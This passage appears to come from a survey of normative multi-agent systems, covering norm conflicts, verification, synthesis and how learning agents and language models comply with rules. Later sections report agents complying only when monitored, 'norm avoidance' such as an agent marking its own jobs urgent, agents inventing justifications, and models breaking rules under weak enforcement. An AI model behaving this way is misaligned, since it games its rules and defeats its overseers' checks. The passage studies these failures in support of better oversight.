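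**Greedy** repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition holds, unless it would cause a contradiction. At the start, only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply, because nothing has yet established that the heating should be on. The Major outranks the Captain, so the Major's order is applied first and the window should be closed. The Captain's order comes next, so the heating should be on. This triggers the Colonel's order, but Greedy skips it because it contradicts the Major's. The result is that the heating should be on and the window closed.

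**Reduction** starts with a guessed answer and tests it. If the guess is heating on and window open, all three orders apply, so Reduction removes their conditions and considers them in order of rank. The Colonel's order comes first and opens the window, the Major's fails because it contradicts the Colonel's, and the Captain's turns the heating on. The result matches the guess, so the guess is the answer. Heating on and window closed fails the same test.

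**Optimization** takes the orders from highest rank to lowest and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. It keeps the Colonel's order, which requires nothing unless there is a duty to turn the heating on. It then keeps the Major's order but rejects the Captain's, which would bring the other two into conflict. The only resulting duty is that the window should be closed.

| Procedure | Heating | Window | Order set aside |
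|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Closed | Colonel's |
| Reduction | On | Open | Major's |
| Optimization | No duty | Closed | Captain's |

Each of the three answers sets aside a different officer's order. They are also the outputs of the three sets in the maxfamily, so the procedures differ only in which set they rank as best.

Liao and colleagues explain the first two answers with formal argumentation, which represents reasoning as arguments that attack one another. An argument here is a chain of norms that starts from a fact. One chain runs from winter to heating to an open window, and another from winter to a closed window. They attack each other because their conclusions are incompatible. The ranks determine which attack succeeds, or "defeats" its target. The program accepts a set of arguments if none of them defeats another and together they defeat every argument outside the set.

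Under the weakest-link principle, an argument is as strong as its lowest-ranking norm that the opposing argument does not share. The argument for opening the window relies on the Captain's order (rank 1), so the Major's argument (rank 2) defeats it, as in Greedy. The last-link principle compares only the final norm in each argument. The argument for opening the window ends with the Colonel's order (rank 3), so it wins, as in Reduction. To reproduce Optimization, Liao and colleagues have to add defeats against every argument that uses a rejected norm.

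The Colonel's order matters only because of the Captain's, which is a reason to judge the chain by its weakest link. But the Colonel is also the highest-ranking officer who has given an order about the window, which is a reason to judge it by its last link.

Suppose the corporal follows Greedy, closes the window and turns the heating on. Because the heating is now on, the Colonel's order applies from the start, and all three procedures, including Greedy, require him to open the window. Acting on Greedy's first answer therefore changes its answer, which makes it a poor choice for an agent that recalculates after each action. Optimization seems the best choice if the corporal may leave the heating off, since he then disobeys only the lowest-ranking officer.

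Argumentation shows why a norm lost, which a list of outputs does not. The Captain could see which order defeated his and challenge the ranking or the principle behind the defeat. A designer has to state that principle as well as the ranks, because the ranks alone are compatible with all three answers.

### The cost of computation

Steen's program, *rio*, reduces reasoning with norms to satisfiability checks, which test whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If it reuses results as inputs but ignores conflicts, the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of norms. If it has to find the maxfamily, the number may double with each added norm. For 20 norms, that is roughly 400 checks in the first case and about a million in the second.

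This worst case is rare in a well-kept rule book. Steen's procedure starts with the whole set and removes norms one at a time only if the set is inconsistent, so a set without conflicts needs one check. (The version printed for illustration omits a step, so for the rules a, b and c it would also return {a} and {c}, which are consistent but not maximal.) Better search techniques help in practice, but they don't change the worst case. The underlying problem belongs to a class that computer scientists expect to remain hard even if each satisfiability check were instant.

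Richer languages for norms can require even more computation. Santos and colleagues describe a method that anticipates conflicts by checking whether a detailed model of the domain is consistent, but this check is intractable in the worst case. A related program saves effort by concentrating on the activities most important to an organisation's goals.

A designer can also resolve conflicts before deployment. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) presents methods for choosing in advance which norms to keep, change or remove, so that the agent can spend its resources on its own tasks. However, a removed norm no longer applies even when it would cause no conflict. In the emergency example, deleting the approval rule would let agents exceed the cap on ordinary days too, whereas constrained output sets that rule aside only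 while the emergency lasts.

### Conflicts between institutions

An agent that belongs to several institutions may face conflicting norms, even if each institution's own norms are consistent. Santos and colleagues repeat an example from Cholvy and Cuppens, in which a man is both a Christian, who must not kill his neighbour, and a soldier, who must kill an enemy when ordered to.

The pool has a conflict of jurisdiction if its members set the cap at 12 and the owner of the hardware sets it at 8. An agent that takes 10 units has overdrawn under the owner's rules but not under the members'. Li and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, define a conflict between institutions this way, as an institutional fact that is true in one and false in another. Their program generates possible sequences of events and searches for those that lead to such a conflict. It detects only direct conflicts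 and works at the design stage, so a designer would need both institutions' rules beforehand.

Cholvy and Cuppens resolve such conflicts with FUSION, a logic that merges several regulations and gives one priority over another. If the owner's rules rank first, the cap is 8. Santos and colleagues point out that the method fails when a norm offers alternatives. Suppose the owner requires agent 1 or agent 2 to run tonight's backup, while the members exempt both. The owner's rule is consistent with each exemption taken alone, so the merged regulation keeps all three statements, which are inconsistent together. Olson and colleagues leave merging norms from different institutions to future work.

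Even with a logic that lacked this flaw, someone would have to decide which institution ranks first. If the owner's rules and the members' rules each give priority to their own side, the dispute over the cap becomes a dispute over priority. The institutions can avoid this by agreeing on a division of authority when an agent joins. For example, the owner could decide how many units the pool supplies in total, and the members could decide how to share them. An owner worried about overheating could then limit the total to 80 units, and the members could still let one agent take 12 if the others took less.

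## How can a designer test and change a set of norms?

If the owner of the hardware cuts the pool's supply to 80 units and the members leave the cap at 10 units per agent, the ten agents can still request 100 units in total without breaking the rules. A designer would want to find that mismatch before the agents do. A program can check for it only if the norms are precise enough to evaluate, and most rules are less precise than they seem.

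### What a norm has to specify

A complete specification of a norm needs an addressee, a condition, a content, a deadline, a sanction and someone to determine whether the norm has been followed. Rule 3 of the pool has the first four: the monitor, an overdraw, a report and the opening of the next round. It has no sanction for a monitor that fails to report, and it does not specify who determines whether a report has arrived.

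Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-agent Systems*, define a conditional norm with four parts, written

(cond, O(φ), d, san) or (cond, F(φ), d, san),

where cond is the condition, φ is what the norm requires or forbids, d is the deadline and san is the sanction. The designer can put the addressee into φ, as in "the monitor has reported". The recogniser has no place in the formula, so the surrounding system has to supply one.

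The norm detaches in any state where cond holds and stays in force even if cond later stops holding. The agent fulfils an obligation if it brings about φ by the deadline, and violates it if the deadline arrives first. The agent violates a prohibition if φ occurs before the deadline. Here is rule 3, with a sanction added, applied to a short run of the pool.

| State | Event | Monitor's duty to report |
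|---|---|---|
| 0 | Round 1 opens | Not in force |
| 1 | Agent 4's use reaches 13 units | Detached |
| 2 | Nothing new in the log | Still in force |
| 3 | The monitor reports agent 4 | Fulfilled |
| 4 | Round 2 opens | Not in force |
| 5 | Agent 7's use reaches 12 units | Detached |
| 6 | Round 3 opens | Violated, so the sanction applies |
| 7 | The monitor reports agent 7 | Not in force |

States 4 and 6 look the same because a round opens in each. State 6 is a violation only because of what happened before it, so these norms have to be evaluated over a whole run. The late report in state 7 does not fulfil the duty, which lapsed when it was violated. A designer who still wants late reports has to add a norm that requires them.

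The formula also has a gap that does not show up in the run. If agents 4 and 7 both overdrew in one round, a single report would fulfil the duty, because "overdraw" and "report" are single facts that do not mention an agent. To match "every overdraw", the designer needs ten norms, one for each agent.

Similar definitions can give different results in edge cases. Suppose an agent must not draw more units until the round closes, and it draws some in the same state in which the round closes. The ban has already ended under the definition above, but the agent has violated it under the definition used in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021), even though Alechina, Dastani and Logan helped to write that paper too.

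### Checking every run

A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds on every run that a model of the system allows. The model is a graph of states and possible steps between them. The designer writes the property in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". If the property fails, the program can usually show a run that violates it.

To test norms, the designer first applies them to the model. Regimentation removes the runs that violate a norm. Sanctions only mark the violating states, so they cannot guarantee an objective by themselves. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe logics for checking a weaker condition, that agents cannot reach a bad state without incurring at least a given set of sanctions.

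Suppose the pool's software suspends any agent that the monitor reported in the previous round, so that the agent gets no units for one round. The designer wants every agent that is not suspended to be able to get 10 units, and every agent that overdraws to be suspended for the next round. To test these objectives under different assumptions about compliance, the designer removes only the violations of agents assumed to comply.

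| Who may violate a norm | Can every unsuspended agent get 10 units? | Does every overdrawing agent sit out the next round? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Yes, because there are none |
| One of the ten agents | No | Yes |
| One of the ten agents, and the monitor | No | No |

The first objective fails when one agent takes 11 units and eight others take 10 each, leaving 9 for the last. A better monitor would not help, because it reports only after the units are gone. A lower cap would help. If the cap is 9, the nine compliant agents use at most 81 units, so a single violator could take up to 19 without leaving anyone else short of the cap. The second objective depends entirely on the monitor, so the designer should spend any oversight money on the monitor.

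A system can also pass such a test trivially. If regimented norms removed every run, anything that should "always" hold would do so because no run would be left to violate it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan assume that at least one run remains, and a designer should check that it does.

The size of the model is the main practical limit. Checking time for CTL, a common temporal logic, grows in proportion to the number of states, which can be enormous. Ten agents can draw up to 100 units between them in about 47 trillion ways. A model that tracks one agent's use and the combined use of the other nine has only 5,151 combinations and is enough for the first objective, but it would not show which of the nine had overdrawn.

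### Searching for norms

In norm synthesis, the designer supplies an objective and a program searches for norms that achieve it. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied an early version in 1995, seeking a social law under which agents in certain designated states could always reach another such state, whatever the other agents did. Dell'Anna and colleagues report that Shoham and Tennenholtz showed finding a useful law to be NP-complete, meaning that a program can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A designer can reasonably try synthesis on a small model, but should expect it to be impractical on some larger ones.

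Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws are static. If a static norm forbids an action in some state, it forbids that action whenever the state recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show with a small example why this can be too rigid. A producer makes one item at a time, and two consumers keep requesting it. Consider the state in which both are waiting:

- If a norm forbids serving the first consumer, the first consumer never gets an item.
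- If it forbids serving the second, the second never does.
- If it forbids neither, the producer may serve the same one every time.

No static norm guarantees that both consumers eventually get what they need, but a norm that depends on whose turn it is does, and so does a queue. Huang and colleagues call such an arrangement a dynamic normative system. Its normative states, such as "first consumer's turn", change with events and determine what the norms forbid.

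The extra power makes the search harder. Finding a dynamic system is EXPTIME-complete, so provably no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe the same of NP-complete problems but haven't proved it. The search is still bounded, because an objective written in CTL never needs more than an exponential number of normative states. In practice, a designer would do better to try a familiar device, such as a queue, and verify it than to search for the best possible system.

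Dynamic norms are also harder for a newcomer to learn, since the same situation can call for different actions at different times. Huang and colleagues show that a program can determine in polynomial time whether a newcomer will eventually recognise the norms no matter how it behaves. Determining whether the newcomer could recognise them by choosing its actions well is PSPACE-complete, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time. Their norms are hard constraints, so the queue guarantees service only if the producer cannot ignore it.

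### Learning from runs that went wrong

To synthesize norms from a model, a designer must know how the agents can behave. The designer of an open system may not know this, but does have logs. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues start from recorded runs, each labelled good or bad according to whether it met the objective, and look for a norm that every bad run violates and no good run does. Finding such a norm is also NP-complete, as is finding the smallest revision of an existing norm that separates the runs in this way.

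Sometimes no conditional norm can separate the good runs from the bad ones. Suppose a good run consists of the states "waiting", "running" and "done", and a bad run is the same except that the job waits for two steps. A conditional norm depends on which states occur and in what order, not on how often a state repeats, so it cannot tell these runs apart. The designer has to record more information, for instance by adding "has waited twice" to the description of a state.

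In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) look for a better norm because a perfect one is hard to find. They ran 100 traffic simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles on a stretch of highway under a randomly chosen speed norm. One norm of this type forbids a vehicle to exceed 70 km/h from when it enters the second kilometre until it reaches the seventh. An evaluator labelled each journey by its carbon dioxide emissions and travel time, but the revision program had no information about what the labels meant. The program generated variants of the norm and chose the one that classified the most journeys correctly.

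The original norms classified 54% of journeys correctly on average. The table compares the program's choice with a variant picked at random.

| Revision | Random variant | Most accurate variant |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening, which turns fewer runs into violations | 52% | 56% |
| Strengthening, which turns more runs into violations | 51% | 75% |
| Alteration, which can do both | 51% | 78% |

The improvement is large, but the original norms were barely more informative than having no norm. About 52.5% of the journeys were good, so a norm that nobody violated would have scored 52.5%.

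### Why the data can mislead

These percentages describe journeys that drivers made under the old norm, and drivers may behave differently under a new one. In the simulations, for example, compliant vehicles sometimes caused traffic jams under a very strict speed limit, and the vehicles stuck behind them could not speed. The log then shows near-perfect compliance and provides little evidence about what effects violations would have had.

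A third factor can also make obeying a norm correlate with meeting the objective. In this invented record of 100 rounds of the pool, the objective is for every job to finish on time.

| | Quiet rounds | Busy rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap obeyed | 36 of 40 on time | 2 of 10 on time | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Cap broken | 9 of 10 on time | 8 of 40 on time | 17 of 50 (34%) |

High demand causes both the overdraws and the delays, so a stricter cap would not raise the success rate. The rate is 90% in quiet rounds and 20% in busy rounds, whether or not agents obey the cap. Obeying the cap seems to more than double the rate over all rounds because agents obey it more often in quiet rounds.

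*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) uses a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another, to learn how obeying or violating a norm relates to meeting the objective. A program then revises the sanctions. In a traffic simulator, this method converged faster than uninformed search. A network for the pool would have to include demand, or it would repeat the mistake in the last column. A safer test is to vary the cap at random between rounds and compare the results, though the agents then have to deal with an unpredictable cap.

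Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to show that a norm defeats its objective. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, imagine a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and the objective that no car spends more than 35 minutes on it. A car driving at the limit takes 40 minutes, so cars can't meet the objective without breaking the norm. They suggest raising the limit to 20 km/h, applying it only to the first half of the road, or applying it only in heavy traffic. The first two changes make the objective achievable, but under the third, a car driving at the limit still takes 40 minutes when traffic is heavy.

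Another suggestion is to cut the fine from 10,000 euros to 5 euros so that more cars break the limit. This might well help traffic, but only by making the law-abiding cars the ones that fail. If a norm works best when agents ignore it, the designer should change the norm rather than the fine.

### Repeal and its effects on the past

Replacing a norm in a running system raises a new problem because the old norm has already produced duties, violations and sanctions. Suppose agent 4 overdraws in round 3 and sits out round 4, and the members then repeal the cap before round 5. Lawyers distinguish abrogation, which ends a norm from that point on, from annulment, which also removes its past effects. Governatori and colleagues have modelled both as revisions of a logical theory.

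Abrogating the norm leaves agent 4's violation on record and its suspension lawful, whereas annulling it means there was no violation and agent 4 should be compensated for the lost round. The round itself can't be given back, so the designer has to provide a substitute, such as extra units later. The pool also has to keep a record of which sanctions resulted from which norm, so that the designer knows what to undo.

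Even when a norm change is not retroactive, the designer must decide what happens to pending duties. If an agent overdrew in round 4 and the members repeal the cap before the monitor reports it, the monitor's duty to report could lapse with the cap or survive it. A program that stores norms separately from the obligations they have already triggered can implement either choice. A program that only recalculates obligations from the current norms will silently drop the duty.

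Max Knobbout, Mehdi Dastani and John-Jules Meyer treat norm change as an operation on the model, so a designer can prove what a new norm would do before adopting it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan illustrate their logic with a norm under which being in a railway station is a violation until the passenger buys a subscription. Adding the norm makes two copies of each state, one where the violation is active and one where the passenger has repaired it. Ten such additions could multiply the size of the model by 1,024. The logic also covers norms that cancel a violation, but it represents change by adding norms, so it does not directly model repeal.

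### Institutions that govern institutions

The members of the pool can change its rules, but other rules limit what they may change and how. *Governing Governance*, a thesis by Thomas King, distinguishes limits on the content of rules from limits on how they are enacted. A European directive or a human rights charter can limit the content of national law, while a parliament must follow a set procedure for its vote to become law.

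King describes rule-makers as loosely tied by norms about which rules they are permitted to enact, and strongly tied by norms that define their power to enact rules. Suppose the owner of the hardware forbids any cap below 5 units. If seven members vote for a cap of 3, they have enacted it but broken the owner's norm. If only six vote for it, the cap is not enacted because they lack the power.

King's framework, PARAGon, checks whether a lower institution's regulations can violate those of a higher one. If they can, it searches for the smallest set of additions, deletions and modifications to the lower institution's counts-as rules that would make its regulations comply. Keeping the changes small is meant to stay close to what the rule-makers originally intended. This is a sensible default, but a small change to the text can have large effects on the agents, so the rule-makers should still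 decide whether to adopt the change.

PARAGon represents enactment with counts-as rules that modify other rules. For example, a government's vote for a change counts as enacting it. King notes one difficulty: changing the counts-as rules also alters the social context that the validity of rule changes depends on.

### A vote that changes the voting rule

Rule 4 of the pool requires a two-thirds vote to change the cap, but it does not cover changes to rule 4 itself. Suppose the designer extends it to "a change of any rule, including this one, needs a two-thirds vote". Seven of the ten agents can now vote to lower the requirement to a simple majority. In the next round, six agents raise the cap to 15, which would have failed a round earlier. The two-thirds rule therefore protects the minority only until seven agents agree to weaken it.

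Seven agents could also vote to require unanimity. Any single agent could then block every later change, including a return to the old rule. To prevent this, the designer can require that a vote to change the threshold meet the old threshold or the new one, whichever is higher. Moving to unanimity would then need all ten votes, and moving to a simple majority would still need seven.

Alf Ross argued in 1969 that a rule cannot authorise its own replacement, because the conclusion would contradict the premise. Giving each rule a date removes this contradiction, because the two-thirds rule then governs the vote in round 5 and the majority rule governs votes from round 6.

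The contradiction returns if the change is retroactive. Suppose seven agents vote for a rule that requires eight votes and also covers their own vote. If the change is valid, seven votes were not enough, so it is invalid. If it is invalid, the old threshold applied and seven votes were enough, so it is valid. The simplest remedy is a rule that no change to the voting procedure applies to a vote already held.

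### From natural language to formal norms

People usually write rules in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them before a program can test them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan discuss a small privacy code that Governatori used in 2015 to question whether temporal logic can express real norms:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden unless a court authorises it.
- Destroying illegally collected information before accessing it excuses the collection.
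- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless collecting personal information is permitted.

Governatori's formal version translates "permitted" as "will eventually happen". As a result, it accepts a run in which someone collects personal and medical information without authorisation and later destroys it, although the code excuses only the first of these acts. Alechina, Dastani and Logan reply, convincingly, that the fault lies in the translation and not in the logic. Their version classifies every run as compliant, excused or violating. But it requires destruction only "eventually", so someone could keep the data for twenty years before destroying it and still be excused. They acknowledge that a real rule would have a time limit.

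Language models can now draft formal rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun used OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write rules in AgentSpec, a language they designed. For agents that control robots, the rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they were nearly always right when they flagged a hazard but missed about 29% of hazards. For driverless cars, the rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios. Newer models may do better. The misses are more worrying than the false alarms, because people can report a false alarm, but a monitor can't detect violations of a rule that was never written.

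A designer can test a translation, whoever wrote it, on runs for which people already agree on the verdict. The run with the medical data would have immediately shown the error in Governatori's formula. Such tests don't help with vague terms, because people disagree about the verdict.

The pool's emergency rule contains such a term. If the designer defines an emergency as a job that a hospital has marked urgent, the monitor can check the condition, but a fire in the server room no longer qualifies, and a payroll job does if a clerk marks it urgent by mistake. An exact limit also lets agents see how far they can go. An agent that might hesitate to take 9 units under a rule against taking "an excessive share" has no reason to hesitate under a cap of 10.

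The designer can instead keep the vague word and appoint an official to apply it. A constitutive norm would make any situation the official declares an emergency count as one, and procedural norms would require the official to hear the agent and decide within the round. The pool's rules could then cover emergencies that nobody had foreseen. A model checker could not predict the official's decision, but it could test the system under both possible answers. Appointing an official suits rare decisions where a mistake would be serious. For a limit that software has to apply thousands of times an hour, an exact number is usually better, even though it is less flexible.

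## Do learning agents comply with norms?

An exact cap is useful only if the agents respond to it. A learning agent's behaviour comes from training, so nobody can tell from its code whether it will respect the cap. In a 2026 experiment with twelve language models, average compliance with a rule in the instructions ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Compliance fell sharply in some models when the instructions described enforcement as weak, and in every model when the user was in a hurry.

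In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It gradually adjusts its policy (its way of choosing actions) to increase the total reward it can expect. Suppose an agent in the computing pool receives a reward of 1 for each finished job. It would start by drawing units more or less at random and soon learn to draw as many as its jobs can use. The cap would not affect what it learns, because the reward does not depend on the cap. Developers also train language models this way, after first training them to predict text.

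### A penalty in the reward

The simplest way to impose a norm on a learner is to subtract a penalty when it breaks the norm, as in NormGym. This is a form of enforcement. Suppose an agent gains 4 by overdrawing, the fine is 10, and the monitor detects an overdraw with probability 0.3. Overdrawing is then worth

4 − 0.3 × 10 = 1

on average, and complying is worth 0, so a learner that maximises its reward will overdraw. It would comply if the detection rate were above 0.4, as in the inspection game, or if the fine were above about 13.3. The learner doesn't need to know either number, because it discovers by trial and error what pays.

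Trial and error can also mislead a learning agent. With a fine of 20, overdrawing loses 2 on average, but about 17% of learners (0.7⁵) would escape detection on all of their first five overdraws and see only gains. Further exploration would usually correct the mistake, unless the learner stopped exploring too soon.

A designer who trains the agent in a simulation can detect every violation, which makes overdrawing worth −6. The agent then learns to comply there, but it may behave differently elsewhere. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training by reward can produce only conditional compliance, which lasts as long as complying brings more reward than violating. If some training rounds are unmonitored and the learner can recognise them, the policy with the highest reward is to comply only in the monitored rounds. In a group whose members monitor one another, overall compliance would then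 depend on the monitoring at its weakest point.

This argument shows which behaviour the reward favours, but agents do not always learn that behaviour. Complying in every round may be easier to learn than distinguishing monitored rounds from unmonitored ones. Still, the argument gives designers a good reason to test agents under weak monitoring as well as strong.

### A filter on actions

A shield is a program that checks each action a learning agent proposes and blocks the forbidden ones. This is regimentation applied to the agent's requests before they reach the pool.

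*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for language-model agents that follow procedural manuals. In the running example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything. Blocking alone did not solve this, because an agent could keep trying blocked calls and never finish.

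Their shield therefore also gives advice. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, where the first rule becomes

¬booked W distance_checked.

W means "weak until", so the agent must not book before it has checked the distance, and must never book if it never checks. A program then treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment, because the agent cannot control some events, such as whether an airline confirms a booking. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. The shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests calls that bring the agent closer to meeting its outstanding duties. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished while a duty remains unmet.

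This partly answers the objection that barriers cannot make an agent meet an obligation. The shield cannot make the agent book the trip, but it can prevent the agent from closing the task without a booking. Anand and colleagues tested the shield on three benchmarks covering eight domains and report that it raised the compliance of small open-weight models above that of proprietary models without a shield.

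A shield fails when its specification or its information is wrong. If the translation omits a rule, the shield lets every violation of that rule through. A second language model reads the task and the tool outputs to establish facts, such as whether there is an urgent reason, and it can also be mistaken. A shield doesn't ensure that the agent has learned the norm either, so the agent may stop complying without the shield.

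### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority writes the norm in temporal logic, and the learner receives a separate reward for satisfying it. The learner and the authority can observe different features of the world.

Suppose an agent in the pool observes only its queue of jobs, while the owner of the hardware also observes the temperature. The owner wants the agent to draw nothing between an overheating alarm and the all-clear. Whether a draw breaks this norm depends on earlier events, so a small program tracks whether the alarm is active. The agent receives this fact along with its view of the queue, and earns the extra reward if it waits. The owner doesn't need to know how the agent represents its jobs.

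The method is still enforcement, and De Giacomo and colleagues claim only that the learner conforms "as much as possible". If waiting earns a reward of 3 and drawing during the alarm earns 4, the learner draws. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead places constraints from deontic logic on a learner that maximises its reward. Its logic lets a program check what the agent ought to do when outcomes are uncertain. This approach does not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

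### A normative reasoner as supervisor

The methods so far need someone to specify which actions to penalize or block, which is difficult when norms have exceptions or override one another. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover to determine this instead. At each step of training, a supervisor translates the current state and the norms into a logic that allows exceptions. The theorem prover derives what is forbidden, and the supervisor penalizes the learner for forbidden actions.

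Neufeld also kept the punishments separate from the reward for the task, and found the approach effective whatever the size of the punishment. For example, suppose a learner in the pool first minimises its expected fines and considers its other gains only to break ties. It will then comply even if the fine for overdrawing is 0.01, because any expected fine is worse than none, however much it would gain by overdrawing.

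A reasoner that supervises the agent during training enforces the norms, but the same reasoner could regiment them if it filtered actions instead. Either way, the reasoner depends on a correct description of the state, which the learner may be able to change. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this danger "norm avoidance", a relative of reward hacking in which the agent exploits the norms. For example, if the pool lifts the cap in emergencies, an agent could learn to mark its own jobs as urgent. The agent would never violate the cap, so the supervisor would never punish it. The thesis proposes ways to mitigate the problem, which requires distinguishing exceptions the agent caused from those with an outside cause.

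### Learning to punish

In all four methods, a designer supplies the enforcement. Other researchers have let learners punish one another. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) places agents in a foraging game where some berries are poisonous but take effect only later, which makes it hard for a learner to connect the harm with the berry. A taboo on the poisonous berries helps, because other agents punish those who eat them.

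Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned to punish violations and comply with taboos faster and more stably, and did better in the middle stages of learning, probably because the extra taboo gave them more practice at punishing and being punished. A larger team led by Köster later wrote the classification of approved and disapproved behaviour by hand in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

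Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had the agents learn the classification too. Agents can "zap" others nearby, which freezes them for a while. Every agent has access to a public record of who could have zapped whom, in what situation, and whether they did. Each trains a classifier Ψ on this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what it sees. An agent that zaps another then receives an extra reward:

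- +α if Ψ ≥ 0.5, meaning that the group would probably disapprove too
- −β if Ψ < 0.5.

In most of the experiments, β was twice α. In one game, berries grow faster the more the planters favour a single colour. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries and the other half from green, and every agent would rather eat than plant. Over 20 training runs, groups with the classifier converged on one colour more than groups without it and earned more in total, even after subtracting the cost of punishments. Agents didn't zap less often overall, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped.

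The colour each group settled on depended partly on chance. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early chance behaviour had set the pattern that everyone then enforced. In a second game, where agents clean up pollution, Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after a set time, because otherwise the group's earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. This may be because once a violation has disappeared, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group will disapprove of it.

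These experiments show that agents can learn a shared pattern of enforcement, but the designers gave them the motive by rewarding them for punishing with the group. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) gives simulated cars at a crossroads a different motive, "guilt", which is a penalty that grows when another car has borne much higher costs. The penalty applies without anyone having to detect anything. However, it depends on cars reporting their costs truthfully, and it makes a car give up a right of way that the existing norm grants it.

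Later work has separated learning a norm from having a reason to follow it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer explicit rules from the behaviour of experienced agents, without sanctions, and the rules persist as members come and go. These agents are already disposed to comply with whatever norms they infer, so the paper leaves open what would motivate agents without that disposition.

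### Language models and stated rules

A language model can read a norm, so it doesn't have to learn it by being punished. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether reading a rule is enough to make a model comply. They asked twelve models to act as a purchasing assistant and gave them instructions to keep costs down and a regulation on purchases over $1,000. The models had to choose among five vendors. The cheapest charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200.

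The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. The small fine was $2,400, with an audit described as "unlikely". The table gives the percentage of compliant choices for five of the models.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
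| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

Certification costs an extra $2,400, so an agent that only minimised expected cost would break the rule under the small fine or with no fine. Yet nearly every model complied with a bare command, so they were doing something other than comparing prices, at least until the instructions mentioned a fine. Gemini went back to complying every time when the fine was large and an audit was likely.

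Okamoto and colleagues liken this fall in compliance to the day-care study, in which a fine increased lateness. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. The parents learned only about a fine, while the models also learned that an audit was unlikely, and that, rather than the fine, may be why they complied less. The effect is also less general than the paper's summary suggests, since five of the twelve models always complied with a command that carried a small fine.

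The neutral wording mentions a regulation but contains no command, so low compliance under it may partly reflect doubt about what the rule requires. With this wording and a small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when the user mentioned an urgent deadline. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what users request. Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered to 100%, but no other model exceeded 45%. Examples of enforcement raised compliance. Grok's rose from 8% to 92% after it was told that another company had been fined.

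In most violations, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation. The test involved one agent at a time and one kind of purchase, and the other companies were only described to the agent. The test therefore shows how a model responds to reports about its peers, and the model may behave differently when it interacts with them.

### Inferring an unstated norm

Groups also have unwritten norms. In *SCENE* (2026), Jacniacki and Bilski placed a language model in a group chat whose other members, played by another language model, followed a hidden norm. In one scenario, students respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, so a sympathetic message breaks the norm. The others then show disapproval, for instance by mocking the newcomer. Six models each took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

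Claude Opus 4.7 repaired its behaviour after 84.3% of sanctions and Mistral Medium 3.1 after 57.6%. The other four models fell in between. Models responded to direct criticism more often (80.4%) than to mockery (61.4%). However, an apology counted as a repair, so a model with a high rate may not have worked out the norm.

A second, more informative measure is whether models that have seen more examples of correct behaviour before their first mistake break the norm less often afterwards, as they should if they learn from watching others. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed this pattern, with rank correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. The four open-weight models showed no clear relationship. Even −0.33 is modest, accounting for only about 11% of the variation in ranks.

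The models' habits also affected compliance, which averaged 99% when a group used informal address and 64% when it used formal address. This suggests that models often comply because the norm matches what they would have done anyway. Jacniacki and Bilski included opposite norms in the test for this reason. *NormAct* (2026), a test for agents that act in a physical setting, uses another method to separate ignorance of a norm from unwillingness to follow it. The same agent faces the same scene with no cue, with a general reminder about norms, or with the specific rule.

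### Sanctioning others

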